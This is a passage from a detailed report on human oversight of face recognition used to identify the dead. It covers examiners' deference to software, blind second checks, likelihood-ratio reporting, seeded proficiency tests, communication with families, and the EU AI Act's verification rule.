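None of these experiments combined a machine's suggestion with photographs of the dead, and such a test may not exist yet. In the closest study, by Wilkinson and colleagues, people compared mortuary photographs with pictures taken in life, without help from software. How strongly mortuary staff defer to a machine is therefore unknown.

Deference is probably stronger when faces are damaged. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people's judgements moved further towards a program's decision when masks covered part of the faces. Swelling or an injury also hides facial detail, but it changes the face too. In the study by Wilkinson and colleagues, 26% of the pictures taken in life had filters, retouching or other alterations, and people with few pictures were more likely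 to get an inconclusive result. If mortuary staff behave like the volunteers who switched most often after a guess, they will be most likely to follow the machine when they have little visual information.

In the experiments with living faces, most people would have done better by simply accepting the machine's answer. Doing that in a mortuary would be dangerous, because in the worked example based on the Australian study, lists that contained only wrong names were almost as common as lists with the right person in first place. The volunteers with a very inaccurate machine did not get worse, even when nobody had told them how inaccurate it was, perhaps because they noticed its mistakes on easy pairs. With badly decomposed faces, there may be few easy pairs on which examiners could notice such mistakes.

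A backlog could have an effect similar to time pressure, although an examiner with 300 bodies to identify has more than two seconds for each face. The pressure of a backlog comes from hours of similar comparisons and from families and officials who want a result, and none of the experiments reproduced it.

The list of names also affects what examiners expect. With a closed list, the software's first choice may usually be right, so the examiner gets used to agreeing with it and may miss the occasional wrong name. White and colleagues cite experiments on identity checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of pairs were mismatched. If most searches of an open list contain no right name, an examiner who gets used to rejecting candidates may also reject the right one. Screening passports for fraud is similar, since by one estimate only about one application in 400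 is fraudulent.

Relatives can defer to a suggestion too. An officer who shows a family a photograph and says the computer has found a match gives them a label, much like those in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on grieving relatives, who may badly want an answer or want the match to be wrong. In either case, what they say afterwards does not independently confirm the match.

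Wilkinson and colleagues argue that when comparing faces after a disaster, excluding the right person is worse than keeping a few wrong ones, because investigators can then check each remaining candidate using DNA, teeth or fingerprints. On that view, an examiner who accepts the machine's suggestion too easily does limited harm, as long as someone does those checks. In Ludhiana, police announced a name based on the face match alone.

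## Making the second check independent

Police in Ludhiana could have checked the name by having a second officer compare the same photographs, or by having a fingerprint examiner compare the dead man's prints with Sandeep Singh's. Both would count as dual verification, but they catch different errors. INTERPOL's *Quality Management Guidelines* list both among the controls a DVI team might use, and make the coordinator of each discipline responsible for choosing suitable controls.

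### A second opinion or a second kind of evidence

A second examiner can catch lapses of attention and judgement, such as an overlooked scar or a conclusion stronger than the photographs support. But if a stranger looks like the dead man, the second examiner sees the same resemblance. The examiners who confirmed the Mayfield fingerprint had this problem. A second examiner also can't tell if someone has filed the photograph under the wrong body number.

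A dental comparison can catch both of those errors. Two men with similar faces rarely have the same fillings, and if the photograph shows a different body, the teeth of the body in the drawer won't match the dental records for that name. It can't catch a label swapped after all the examinations are over, because the face and dental comparisons will both have supported the same name, which is then attached to the wrong coffin. Only a check at release, like the DNA tests on the Air India coffins in London, would find that. Dentists also make mistakes, so the dental comparison needs its own second examiner.

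### How many errors survive

The earlier calculation for a program and an examiner also works for two people. Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong names they see. If their errors are independent, the share that survives both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If the second examiner knows the first answer and repeats half of the errors, the share is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Out of 10,000 wrong names, two independent examiners approve one, while a pair in which one examiner knew the other's answer approves 50. Either pair would satisfy a law that only requires two people to confirm a match.

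Hiding the first answer does not make the errors fully independent, because some comparisons are difficult for everyone. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* describes a study that tested examiners twice, several months apart. In the first test they missed 8.8% of true matches. If errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat about 8.8% of those misses, but the study's estimate was 19%. Two examiners working blind would therefore both miss about 1.7% of true matches, rather than the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent.

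Examiners who repeated the test made the same error in 30% of cases. A colleague is more likely to catch the error, partly because a few examiners account for a disproportionate share of the misses, so someone picked at random is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who missed the match. This is a reason to assign second examiners at random rather than in fixed pairs. These figures cover only missed matches, and false matches to lookalikes from a large search may be harder to catch.

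### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

The same dependence affects likelihood ratios. For two results *A* and *B*, the combined LR is

LR(*A* and *B*) = LR(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*, same person) / P(*B* | *A*, different people)

The fraction on the right equals *B*'s own LR only if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that *A* does not help to predict *B* either among pairs from the same person or among pairs from different people.

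Two face programs run on one photograph fail this condition badly. In the earlier example, 5,000 people are missing and a face match has an LR of 3,000. Suppose a second program, also with an LR of 3,000 when used alone, matches the same two pictures. Multiplying the two LRs gives 9 million, which appears to raise the probability that the name is right from 37.5% to 99.9%. But a stranger who resembles the dead man closely enough to pass one program will often pass the other. If the second program accepts 95% of the correct pairs that the first accepted, and half of the wrong ones, it adds an LR of only 1.9 (0.95 / 0.5). The combined LR is then 5,700, and the probability is 53%.

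A dental comparison would be much more useful, even with an LR of 2,000 rather than 3,000. Faces and fillings are close to independent among unrelated people, so the combined LR would be about 6 million and the probability 99.9%. Independence is a weaker assumption for brothers, who may have similar jaws as well as similar faces.

It also fails if the dentist knows that the software has already proposed a name. A dentist who reads an unclear X-ray as supporting that name is partly repeating the face match. The dentist still needs the proposed person's records, but a coordinator can send them with those of several other missing people of similar age. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes this kind of evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick the right reference material from among decoys.

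### Examining the body before the candidates

Nobody seems to have tested a complete blind procedure on photographs of the dead. One can be put together from methods researchers have proposed for fingerprints, firearms and police face searches, and from INTERPOL's rules for reconciliation. It needs a coordinator who runs the search, keeps the scores and takes no part in the comparison.

Before seeing any candidate, the examiner studies only the post-mortem photographs. They write down the features they can make out, such as ear shape, scars and visible teeth, and note which areas swelling or injury has changed. They also decide whether the face is good enough to support an identification, good enough only to exclude people, or unusable. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, fingerprint examiners sorted unknown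 prints into the same three groups before they saw the comparison print.

This order is the core of linear sequential unmasking, which *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed to reduce bias in forensic decisions. It prevents an examiner from finding a faint scar on the dead man's chin only because the candidate has one. Examiners can still revise their notes after seeing the candidates, but the method limits such changes and requires a record of them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI put more emphasis on this order partly because of the Mayfield error.

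Next, the examiner sees the candidates one at a time, in random order and without scores. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) recommends this for police searches after an experiment with 149 members of the public. Each volunteer compared a picture of an offender with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated the face labelled 98 most similar, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face labelled 84. Yet the scores made no difference to whom they chose, as each label received about a third of the choices.

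Personal details had a stronger effect on the choice. In another task with different faces, the candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes received 51% of the choices, and the other two received 26% and 23%. Hiding the scores is therefore not enough. In a mortuary, the equivalent detail might be that a missing man was last seen near where the body lay. That fact is relevant to the identification, but it belongs in the prior probability, and it is counted twice if it also makes the examiner see a closer resemblance between the man and the body.

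In the task with scores, 74% of the volunteers picked someone, although the right answer was "none of them". Stewart and Kukucka therefore also suggest reminding examiners that the right person may not be on the list.

The examiner then records a conclusion for each candidate. The coordinator may reveal the scores only after that, and any change of mind goes into the file next to the original answer. Hiding the scores until then has a drawback, since people in the earlier experiments did better when they saw an accurate program's verdict. The coordinator can still use the score afterwards, but can't multiply its likelihood ratio by a likelihood ratio for the examiner's opinion, because both come from the same photographs.

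### A second examiner who does not know the answer

INTERPOL's guide requires one member or team to recommend an identification and another to verify it independently, but its instructions for reconciliation don't define "independently". For the check to be blind, the second examiner needs the original photographs and the whole candidate list in a new random order. If the coordinator sends only the chosen candidate, the second examiner knows whom the first examiner chose. If only proposed matches go for verification, the second examiner knows that the first chose someone, so the coordinator should mix in some cases where the first examiner rejected everyone. Rechecking these cases also gives the operation a chance to find missed matches.

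The best measurement of what blinding changes comes from real firearms cases, in which examiners judge whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services summarises a field study, published in 2020, in which reviewers disagreed with 12.5% of the first examiners' conclusions when they knew them and 42.3% when they did not. If the two sets of cases were comparable, knowing the first conclusion suppressed about 70% of the disagreements.

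Many of those disagreements may have been small, because the examiners were judging how strong the evidence was, not just whether it matched. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) also points out that nobody knew the right answers, so the study can't show that blind review made the conclusions more accurate.

Reviewers who know the first answer sometimes miss errors. At Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same weapon, because they differed in features shared by all guns of the same design. One examined them twice and missed the difference both times, according to Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, an opinion article by Scurich. In a 2023 proficiency test on bullets, examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of the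 harder comparisons. One examiner who made this error reported that a colleague who knew the examiner's answer had verified it and agreed without discussion.

Scurich and Albright call verification of this kind "worse than ineffective", because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion separately. That goes a little too far as a general rule, since the second examiner in the example above knew the answer and still halved the number of errors. The harm comes when a board treats the remaining 0.5% error rate as if it were 0.01%.

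If the two examiners disagree, the name goes on hold. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory in Texas, has examiners who disagree discuss the case first and brings in a third only if they can't agree. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that 8 of the lab's first 40 blind verifications in firearms cases led to a discussion, and none needed a third examiner. The differences may have been easy to resolve, but agreement after a discussion may also partly reflect rank. In the field study, the odds that an examiner's conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners. A mortuary should keep both original conclusions in the file and look for new evidence, which is usually justified under the formula for holds.

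Blind verification takes more time because the second examiner has to repeat the work, not just read the first examiner's notes. Suppose a mortuary has 300 bodies, each with 20 candidates, and a comparison takes three minutes. Making every comparison once takes 300 hours. Repeating them all takes another 300, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. Houston's firearms section limited blind verification to one case a month, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. An operation that doesn't have time to repeat every comparison could repeat those behind each name an examiner proposes, plus a random sample of the rest.

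### What the board adds

The reconciliation team prepares the case for the identification board. Under INTERPOL's guide, the team sorts the records by sex and age, and specialists compare the most promising pairs. They may identify the person, reject the match or describe it as possible or probable. Staff audit the file before it goes to the board.

The board should consist of the most experienced experts in the operation, such as the heads of pathology, dentistry, fingerprints and biology, and the DVI commander or a delegate. They review the evidence in each case, send it back if it is insufficient, reassess failed matches and sign the report. The guide allows the team to use software but describes it as only "a helpful tool".

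The board does not provide a third independent examination, because its members run the sections that produced the evidence. A head of dentistry is unlikely to be the first to doubt a dental match from the same section. The board is better placed to notice conflicts between disciplines, for example when the pathologist estimates an age of 50 and the face match is to a man of 22. It can also check that the photograph, the dental chart and the DNA sample all carry the same body number, and whether the face match and the family's recognition depend on the same picture. To do this, its members need to see each conclusion and who knew what when it was reached.

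### Seeded tests

Examiners can still follow the machine even when a procedure looks independent on paper. A manager can reveal this with a seeded test, slipping a case with a known answer into routine work so that the examiner treats it like any other.

To measure examiners' deference to the machine, the manager could take a body already identified by DNA, remove that person's photographs from the gallery and run the search. Every name on the list is then wrong, so any acceptance is a false match. If the manager shows the scores and ranking to only a randomly chosen half of the examiners, the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups measures how much the machine's suggestion sways them. The manager must withdraw each test before it reaches the board, and nobody may contact the family of a person named in a test.

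INTERPOL's quality guidelines call for a yearly proficiency test, but only for examiners whose conclusions can identify someone without support from another discipline. The guidelines give fingerprints, dentistry and DNA as examples, so the rule may not cover people who compare faces. A weakness of ordinary proficiency tests is that people know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

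Disguising a test takes work. From 2015 to 2018, Houston's quality staff submitted 973 blind cases across six disciplines. Examiners completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily by the laboratory's own criteria, and recognised 51 as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, and one examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives examiners a gift card for a correct guess and charges them a dollar for a wrong one. It aims to make tests 5% of casework, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that police in the Netherlands submitted 21 firearms tests as real cases in 2015 and 2016.

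Examiners may answer differently when they recognise a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on an analysis of the Houston data in which firearms examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted the test. The analysis covers only 11 examiners, and the journal that published it is investigating concerns about the paper. If mortuary examiners also become more cautious when they spot a test, the results will make them look less deferential than they are.

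Small programmes can't establish a low error rate. Houston's examiners had completed 25 of the firearms tests by the end of 2018, and 25 tests without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. To show with 95% confidence that its examiners accept fewer than 1% of lists containing only wrong names, a mortuary would need about 300 tests with such lists and no errors. If these tests made up 5% of casework, that would take 6,000 cases, so several organisations would have to pool their results.

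Adding decoys to real candidate lists provides data faster. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces known to be wrong, such as those of people who died before the crime. A mortuary could use lookalikes whom DNA has already matched to other bodies. Suppose half of the strangers on its lists are decoys, and examiners choose a decoy on 2% of lists. They probably choose one of the other strangers on about another 2%, and without the decoys nobody would have noticed those errors. The estimate holds only if the decoys resemble the dead person as closely as the software's own candidates do.

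### When only a face is available

Investigators can use even a doubtful face match to decide whose records to request. They can ask that person's dentist for X-rays, look for fingerprints on an identity card application, or take DNA from a parent.

Sometimes the name leads to no records. The person may never have seen a dentist, and the relatives may be dead or out of reach. More photographs of the person help a little, because they can show whether the resemblance depended on one camera angle, but a true lookalike will still resemble the dead person in most of them. Evidence other than the face helps more. For example, a missing man's mother might describe a surgical scar on his abdomen that one man in 500 has, and the body might have the same scar. If the LR is 3,000 for the face and 500 for the scar, the combined LR is 1.5 million. If 5,000 people are missing, the probability that the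 name is right is 99.7%. This calculation is valid only if she described the scar before anyone told her about the body.

That is still below a 99.9% threshold, so the board would have to hold the name or find one more independent detail, such as a healed fracture on an old X-ray. On a small closed list, the same two pieces of evidence would be more than enough, and INTERPOL's guide allows a board to accept such a combination.

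If a face match is the only evidence, a second examiner or another face program can't make up for what is missing, however carefully the coordinator blinds the comparison. The name should stay in the file as a lead, and the body and the missing person should remain in the search. An unconscious patient matched only by face may wake up and be able to say who they are, so hospital staff should keep the proposed name separate from the patient's confirmed details until then.

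## Reporting a proposed identity and overseeing the system

An identification board usually decides from a written file, without seeing the comparison itself. If the file makes weak evidence look conclusive, careful blind examinations beforehand won't prevent a false match.

### Correcting a "93% match"

Suppose an operator runs the invented face program from the earlier examples on a mortuary photograph, searches pictures of 5,000 missing people and files this report:

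> Facial recognition result: 93% match. Body PM 44 0217 is missing person 1184.

The program gave a similarity score of 0.93, and the operator turned it into a percentage that looks like a probability. Nothing in the report shows how many people the program searched or whether anyone had tested it on the dead. The operator has also announced an identification, which only the coroner or an equivalent authority can make. A better report would be:

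> We used version 4.2 of the program to compare a mortuary photograph of body PM 44 0217 with passport photographs of 5,000 missing people. Person 1184 had a similarity score of 0.93, which is not a probability. Seven other people scored between 0.92 and 0.94. In our validation tests, 10 of 500 same-person pairs and 15 of 10,000 independent different-person pairs scored in this range, so such a score is about 13 times more probable if the photographs show the same person than if they show unrelated people (95% interval: 6 to 30). We did not consider whether the body could be a brother of person 1184. Each same-person pair combined a mortuary photograph with a picture taken in life, and most of the faces were undamaged. This body's face is swollen, so the figure of 13 may be less reliable here. If the body is one of the 5,000 people and each was equally likely beforehand, the probability that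 it is person 1184 is about 0.3%. This result is a lead for an examiner and does not identify the body.

The interval is wide because only 25 test pairs scored in this range. Under the invented costs used earlier to set thresholds, a probability of 0.3% justifies showing the name to an examiner, but not requesting dental records or telephoning the family.

Most of the additions follow published standards. Part 5 of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), a voluntary international standard also known as ISO 21043, covers reporting. Every report must describe the items with their identifiers, the examinations and the results, and identify the person responsible. It should also include known limitations, but a laboratory may leave them out if it states that they are available on request. That is a poor option for a board with hundreds of files, because its members may never ask. The standard also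 recommends recording whether the laboratory analysed an item despite doubts about its suitability. In a mortuary, such items would include a badly swollen face.

SWGDAM's 2024 guidelines require every report to state the two hypotheses behind an LR, but both may be false. In the guidelines' sample report, the laboratory tests whether the remains come from a brother of Jeffrey Doe or from an unrelated person, and treats the resulting LR of 170,000 as strong evidence that they are Joe Doe's. That is sound only if Joe is Jeffrey's only missing brother, because the result would support any other missing brother equally. The guidelines recommend testing such alternatives where the case calls for it.

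A number that software uses for ranking may also be unsuitable for a report. CODIS, the FBI's DNA database software, calculates LRs to rank possible families, but SWGDAM tells laboratories not to report these LRs because CODIS combines data from several population groups. Laboratories therefore recalculate the LR with other software before reporting it. The right family can also rank below a wrong one if only more distant relatives in the right family have given DNA.

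Limits can also concern the examiner. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by the board of the Forensic Anthropology Society of Europe, suggests discussing whether information was missing or irrelevant information may have affected the analysis. It adds that a report need only cover significant sources of uncertainty.

Once the examiner has recorded a conclusion, the screen could show the calibrated likelihood ratio and its interval instead of a percentage, the size of the gallery, and the number of missing people who have no usable photograph. It should display a warning if the image is unlike those used in the validation tests, and "none of these people" should be as easy to select as a name.

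### Reading an LR as a probability

An LR of 13 means that the score is 13 times more probable if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. Readers can easily misread this as meaning that the photographs are 13 times more likely to show the same person than different people. Odds of 13 to 1 are a probability of 93%, so in this example the mistake happens to give the figure in the bad report.

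Statisticians call this mistake the transposed conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. The 93% figure must be wrong, because seven other people also have LRs of about 13, and eight people can't each have a 93% chance of being the same body.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), tells examiners to report how probable the findings are under each hypothesis, not how probable the hypotheses are. For England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) provides a standard paragraph for reports. It explains that findings can support one hypothesis over another without making it the more likely of the two, because which one is more likely also depends on the other evidence.

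Both documents were written mainly for courts, where a judge or jury weighs the rest of the evidence. An identification board has to do that weighing itself, and it can't apply a 99.9% threshold to a likelihood ratio (LR) alone. The examiner can add a short table showing the probability of a correct identification that the LR would give for different numbers of missing people. The board then chooses the prior and has to record its reasons.

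### Words or numbers

Laboratories often translate LRs into words. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute has used LRs in all its departments since 2010, but forensic examiners usually express them verbally. The table compares ENFSI's example scale with the one in the Regulator's guidance.

| LR | ENFSI: support for the first hypothesis | ENFSI: alternative wording | Regulator's wording |
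|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Far more probable | None |
| Above 1 million | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | None |

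(ENFSI's "weak" range starts at 2, while the Regulator treats anything up to about 3 as no help either way.)

"Much more probable" therefore means an LR in the thousands on one scale and in the hundreds on the other. The sample reports in SWGDAM's guidelines call an LR of 2,000 "moderate support" and one of 170,000 "strong evidence", whereas ENFSI would call them strong and very strong, respectively.

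Even specialists disagree about the ranges. Aggadi and colleagues write that "strong support" on the ENFSI scale means 10,000 to 1 million, but the guideline's table assigns that range to "very strong support". In the two European face comparison tests they analysed, "very strong support" meant 100 to 10,000. The examiners in those tests could see the ranges, yet for a typical pair with an LR above 1, about 75% of them chose a phrase too strong for the LR calculated from everyone's answers.

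Readers may take "weak support" for a name as a hint that the name is wrong, even though the evidence slightly favours it. ENFSI requires examiners to add an explanation where this could happen.

ENFSI considers it incorrect for a laboratory to use different scales for different types of evidence. The Regulator allows each discipline its own scale, as long as guidance explains the scale with examples. A single scale suits an identification board better, because its members read face, dental and DNA results side by side and need "strong" to mean the same in each.

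Numbers avoid these ambiguities but can suggest more precision than the data support. The Regulator's solution is to match the form of the answer to the data:

- With enough relevant, good-quality data, the examiner reports the LR itself, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more.
- With limited data, the examiner gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", together with the verbal equivalent.
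- With only personal experience to go on, the examiner uses words alone and states that other experts may disagree.

The guidance also forbids converting a phrase back into a number, so a board can't multiply "strong support" by the prior odds or combine it with the likelihood ratio for a scar. The opinion of an examiner who has never taken tests with known answers can help decide which records to request, but it can't count towards a numerical threshold.

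### What to tell families about a provisional name

A family may first suspect that investigators have a possible identification when someone calls to ask for the name of their relative's dentist or for a DNA sample. The caller can explain that the team is checking several missing people, including their relative, and has not yet made an identification. Saying "The computer has found a match" would be narrowly accurate, but most people would take it to mean that their relative had died.

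Some families will ask how likely the identification is to be correct. If the probability is 37.5%, the caller can say that out of every eight families with a result like this, about three will learn that the body is their relative's and five will not. Officials would not normally volunteer a result that uncertain, but a family may have asked at the ante-mortem interview to hear early.

Investigators should ask the family about scars, surgery and jewellery before describing the body or showing a photograph, so that neither influences the family's answers. If software such as FlowID has edited the photograph, investigators need to tell the family.

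Before they give a sample, relatives should also know that DNA can reveal that a father or brother is not a biological relative. SWGDAM recommends that laboratories have a policy for reporting such findings, and that consent forms state how widely a laboratory may search the profile. It leaves the rules on releasing names and family relationships to each laboratory.

While the name is provisional, officials should keep it off the death register, the coffin and any public list, and continue searching for the missing person. They should tell the family in writing which results are outstanding and when someone will next call, whether or not there is news. If a test rules the name out, officials should tell the family promptly and remind them that this doesn't show whether their relative is alive.

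### When a confirmed identification is wrong

Suppose a board has released A's body to B's family, and a later test casts doubt on the identification. Officials should first stop anything they can't undo, such as a planned cremation. A laboratory then takes fresh samples from the remains and from B's relatives, because retesting the old samples would not reveal whether someone had swapped labels before the samples reached the laboratory.

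If the new result excludes B, staff reopen both files. They return B to the list of missing people and A's body to the list of unidentified bodies. They also have to recheck any body they had ruled out as B's because they thought they had already found B. Otherwise B's body could remain in storage with a file that wrongly rules out B.

Officials should tell B's family in person before making any public statement, and the family should not have to arrange or pay for an exhumation. If A's identity is known, officials should tell A's family at about the same time. They should not wait until they can tell B's family where B is, because that could take years, during which the family would be tending a grave they believe to be B's.

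ISO 21043 has a clause on supplementing, amending and withdrawing reports. A withdrawn report should stay in the file, clearly marked, with the reason and date. Everyone who received it needs the correction, including the registrar, the police and any DNA database, because a single uncorrected copy can put the wrong name back into use. Investigators also have to find the cause of the error and check other cases it may have affected, such as names proposed by the same software version or bodies handled on the same shift as a swapped label.

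ENFSI requires a warning in each report that new information may change the conclusions. For example, an LR of 1.2 million gives a probability of 99.92% when 1,000 people are missing, which meets a 99.9% threshold. If the list later grows to 5,000, the same LR gives 99.6%, which does not. The laboratory's LR is still valid, but the board has to review its decision and order another test if it can.

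### The EU's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for confirming matches from remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, an organisation may not act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

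The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two people. The rule doesn't prohibit the second person from knowing the first one's answer, although "separately" could be read as requiring independent work. Two officers who compared the same photographs one after the other would probably comply.

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could cover much of the work of identifying the dead and missing, such as a police search for the victims of a bombing. A hospital trying to name an unconscious patient would still need two people to confirm the identification.

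The rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The rule will now apply to this category of system from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

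It is unclear whether the rule covers images of the dead. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes these systems as identifying "natural persons", and the definition of biometric data on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers only personal data. The Act takes its definition of personal data from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Recital 27 excludes the dead. On that reading, a tool designed only to compare mortuary photographs falls outside the rule.

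There are arguments for the opposite view. The gallery may contain living people, and a false match can wrongly identify one of them as dead. Many products also search for both the living and the dead, and the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. No ruling seems to have settled the question, so an operator would be wise to have two people confirm every name.

For living people, the Act generally bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, but Holla's *AI Act explained* lists locating missing persons among the exceptions. The rules for high-risk systems still apply to these searches.

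### Data about the dead, and places without a specific law

The GDPR lets each EU country make its own rules on data about the dead. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death, while British data protection law covers only living people. An identification file also contains data about the living, including relatives' DNA, addresses and medical histories, and a dead person's DNA reveals something about their living family. Until a board has confirmed a death, the safest course is to treat a missing person's records as those of a living person.

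Kava and Karunakaran reported in July 2026, in *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny*, that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. So when police in Ludhiana announced the wrong name two months later, no facial recognition statute required a second person to confirm it first. The AI Act might not have prevented the error either. Its two-person rule would not yet have applied, the police might have qualified for the exception, and the rule might not have covered the man in the photograph because he was dead.

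Humanitarian organisations often work where national law is weak or where the authorities are a party to the conflict. The ICRC has its own data protection rules and, since 2019, a policy that limits its use of biometrics to specified purposes, including tracing missing people and identifying remains. Such a policy can be stricter than local law, but a family harmed by a mistake may have no outside regulator to turn to.

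Even careful organisations can have data stolen. In January 2022, the ICRC disclosed that attackers had broken into servers holding information on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families. The risk of a breach is a reason to keep as little data as possible, but correcting a false match may require records and samples from many years earlier. An organisation can reduce the risk of keeping these records by storing names separately from DNA profiles and face templates, and by letting only a few people link them.

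### Controls while the system is in use

The table shows the status of the main controls in December 2026.

| Control | Required | Practised or recommended | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | In general terms, by forensic standards | Researchers have tested faces, irises and scans of the dead | A rule requiring tests on post-mortem images |
| Logs | In the EU from December 2027, for systems the AI Act covers | Forensic case files | A record of every search and candidate, kept for decades |
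| Retained samples | No general rule found | SWGDAM recommends them; Italy kept bone samples after Operation Melilli | A sample from every body before cremation |
| Delay before cremation | No general rule found | Humanitarian bodies oppose cremating unidentified bodies | A fixed delay after an identification |
| Random retesting | No | Only retesting after doubts arose | A yearly random sample |
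| Public error register | No | The ICRC has published results for Trace the Face | A register of false matches |
| Suspension | In the EU from December 2027, if a covered system presents a serious risk | Left to each organisation | Numerical limits set in advance |

Part 4 of ISO 21043, on interpretation, covers opinions from both people and statistical models. ISO requires documented methods that suit their intended use, and recommends supporting them with validation studies. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) favours methods that laboratories have validated under casework conditions. For a mortuary, that means testing on photographs of the dead. An organisation's own rules should explicitly require this, as well as new tests after every software update, since a new version may produce different scores from the same photographs.

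The AI Act will require the systems it covers to log when someone used them, which database was searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. Users must keep these logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for this work, because the errors at Patio 29 took more than a decade to confirm. The Act also doesn't require logs of images that produced no match, so an investigator looking for a missed match might find no trace of the search. A fuller log would record every search, with the software version, the settings, all the candidates and their scores, and each examiner's conclusion before and after seeing the scores.

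SWGDAM considers it good practice to cut and keep a piece of bone for future tests. But its sample wording includes a request for a copy of the death certificate after an identification, so that the laboratory can delete the relatives' DNA from the national database. This protects the relatives' privacy, but if the identification was wrong, the database no longer contains the profiles that would have matched the right body. Laboratories could ask relatives to let them keep a sealed copy of the profiles for a fixed period, outside the searchable database.

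Before a cremation, the laboratory should confirm that it can get a DNA profile from the retained sample, because without one the sample can't be used to check the person's identity later. The cremation should wait until that result and the results of any outstanding independent test have arrived.

Retesting randomly chosen cases would let an operation estimate its error rate, which it can't do from known mistakes alone. Suppose it has closed 5,000 cases and retests 250 of them. If 50 of the 5,000 names are wrong, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If only five are wrong, the chance is 23%. Retesting on this scale would expose a badly flawed system, but could not show that 99.9% of its names were right. The operation could also retest a larger share of the names that only just passed the threshold, as long as it calculates their error rate separately.

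Some of the random checks should use a new sample, taken from the body in the coffin just before release, so that they also catch swapped bodies. Families should hear about the random checks at the start, so that they don't take one as a sign that something has gone wrong.

A public register would list each false match without naming the people involved, and give its cause, how it was discovered and how long it took to correct. It also has to include how many identifications the organisation made and how many it retested. Otherwise an organisation that never checks its work would appear to have the best record.

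Managers should agree on the grounds for suspension before they start using a system, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. One false match that the software helped to cause could trigger a pause until someone finds the cause. Seeded tests allow an earlier warning. Suppose the limit is that examiners accept a name from no more than 1% of lists that contain only wrong names, and the manager suspends the system after four or more acceptances in 100 such tests. If the true rate is 1%, the manager will suspend the system by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the manager will suspend it about 74% of the time.

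During a suspension, staff continue to work on fingerprints, teeth and DNA. They put unconfirmed identifications that depend on the software back on hold and retest the confirmed ones first, starting with any body that a family plans to cremate.
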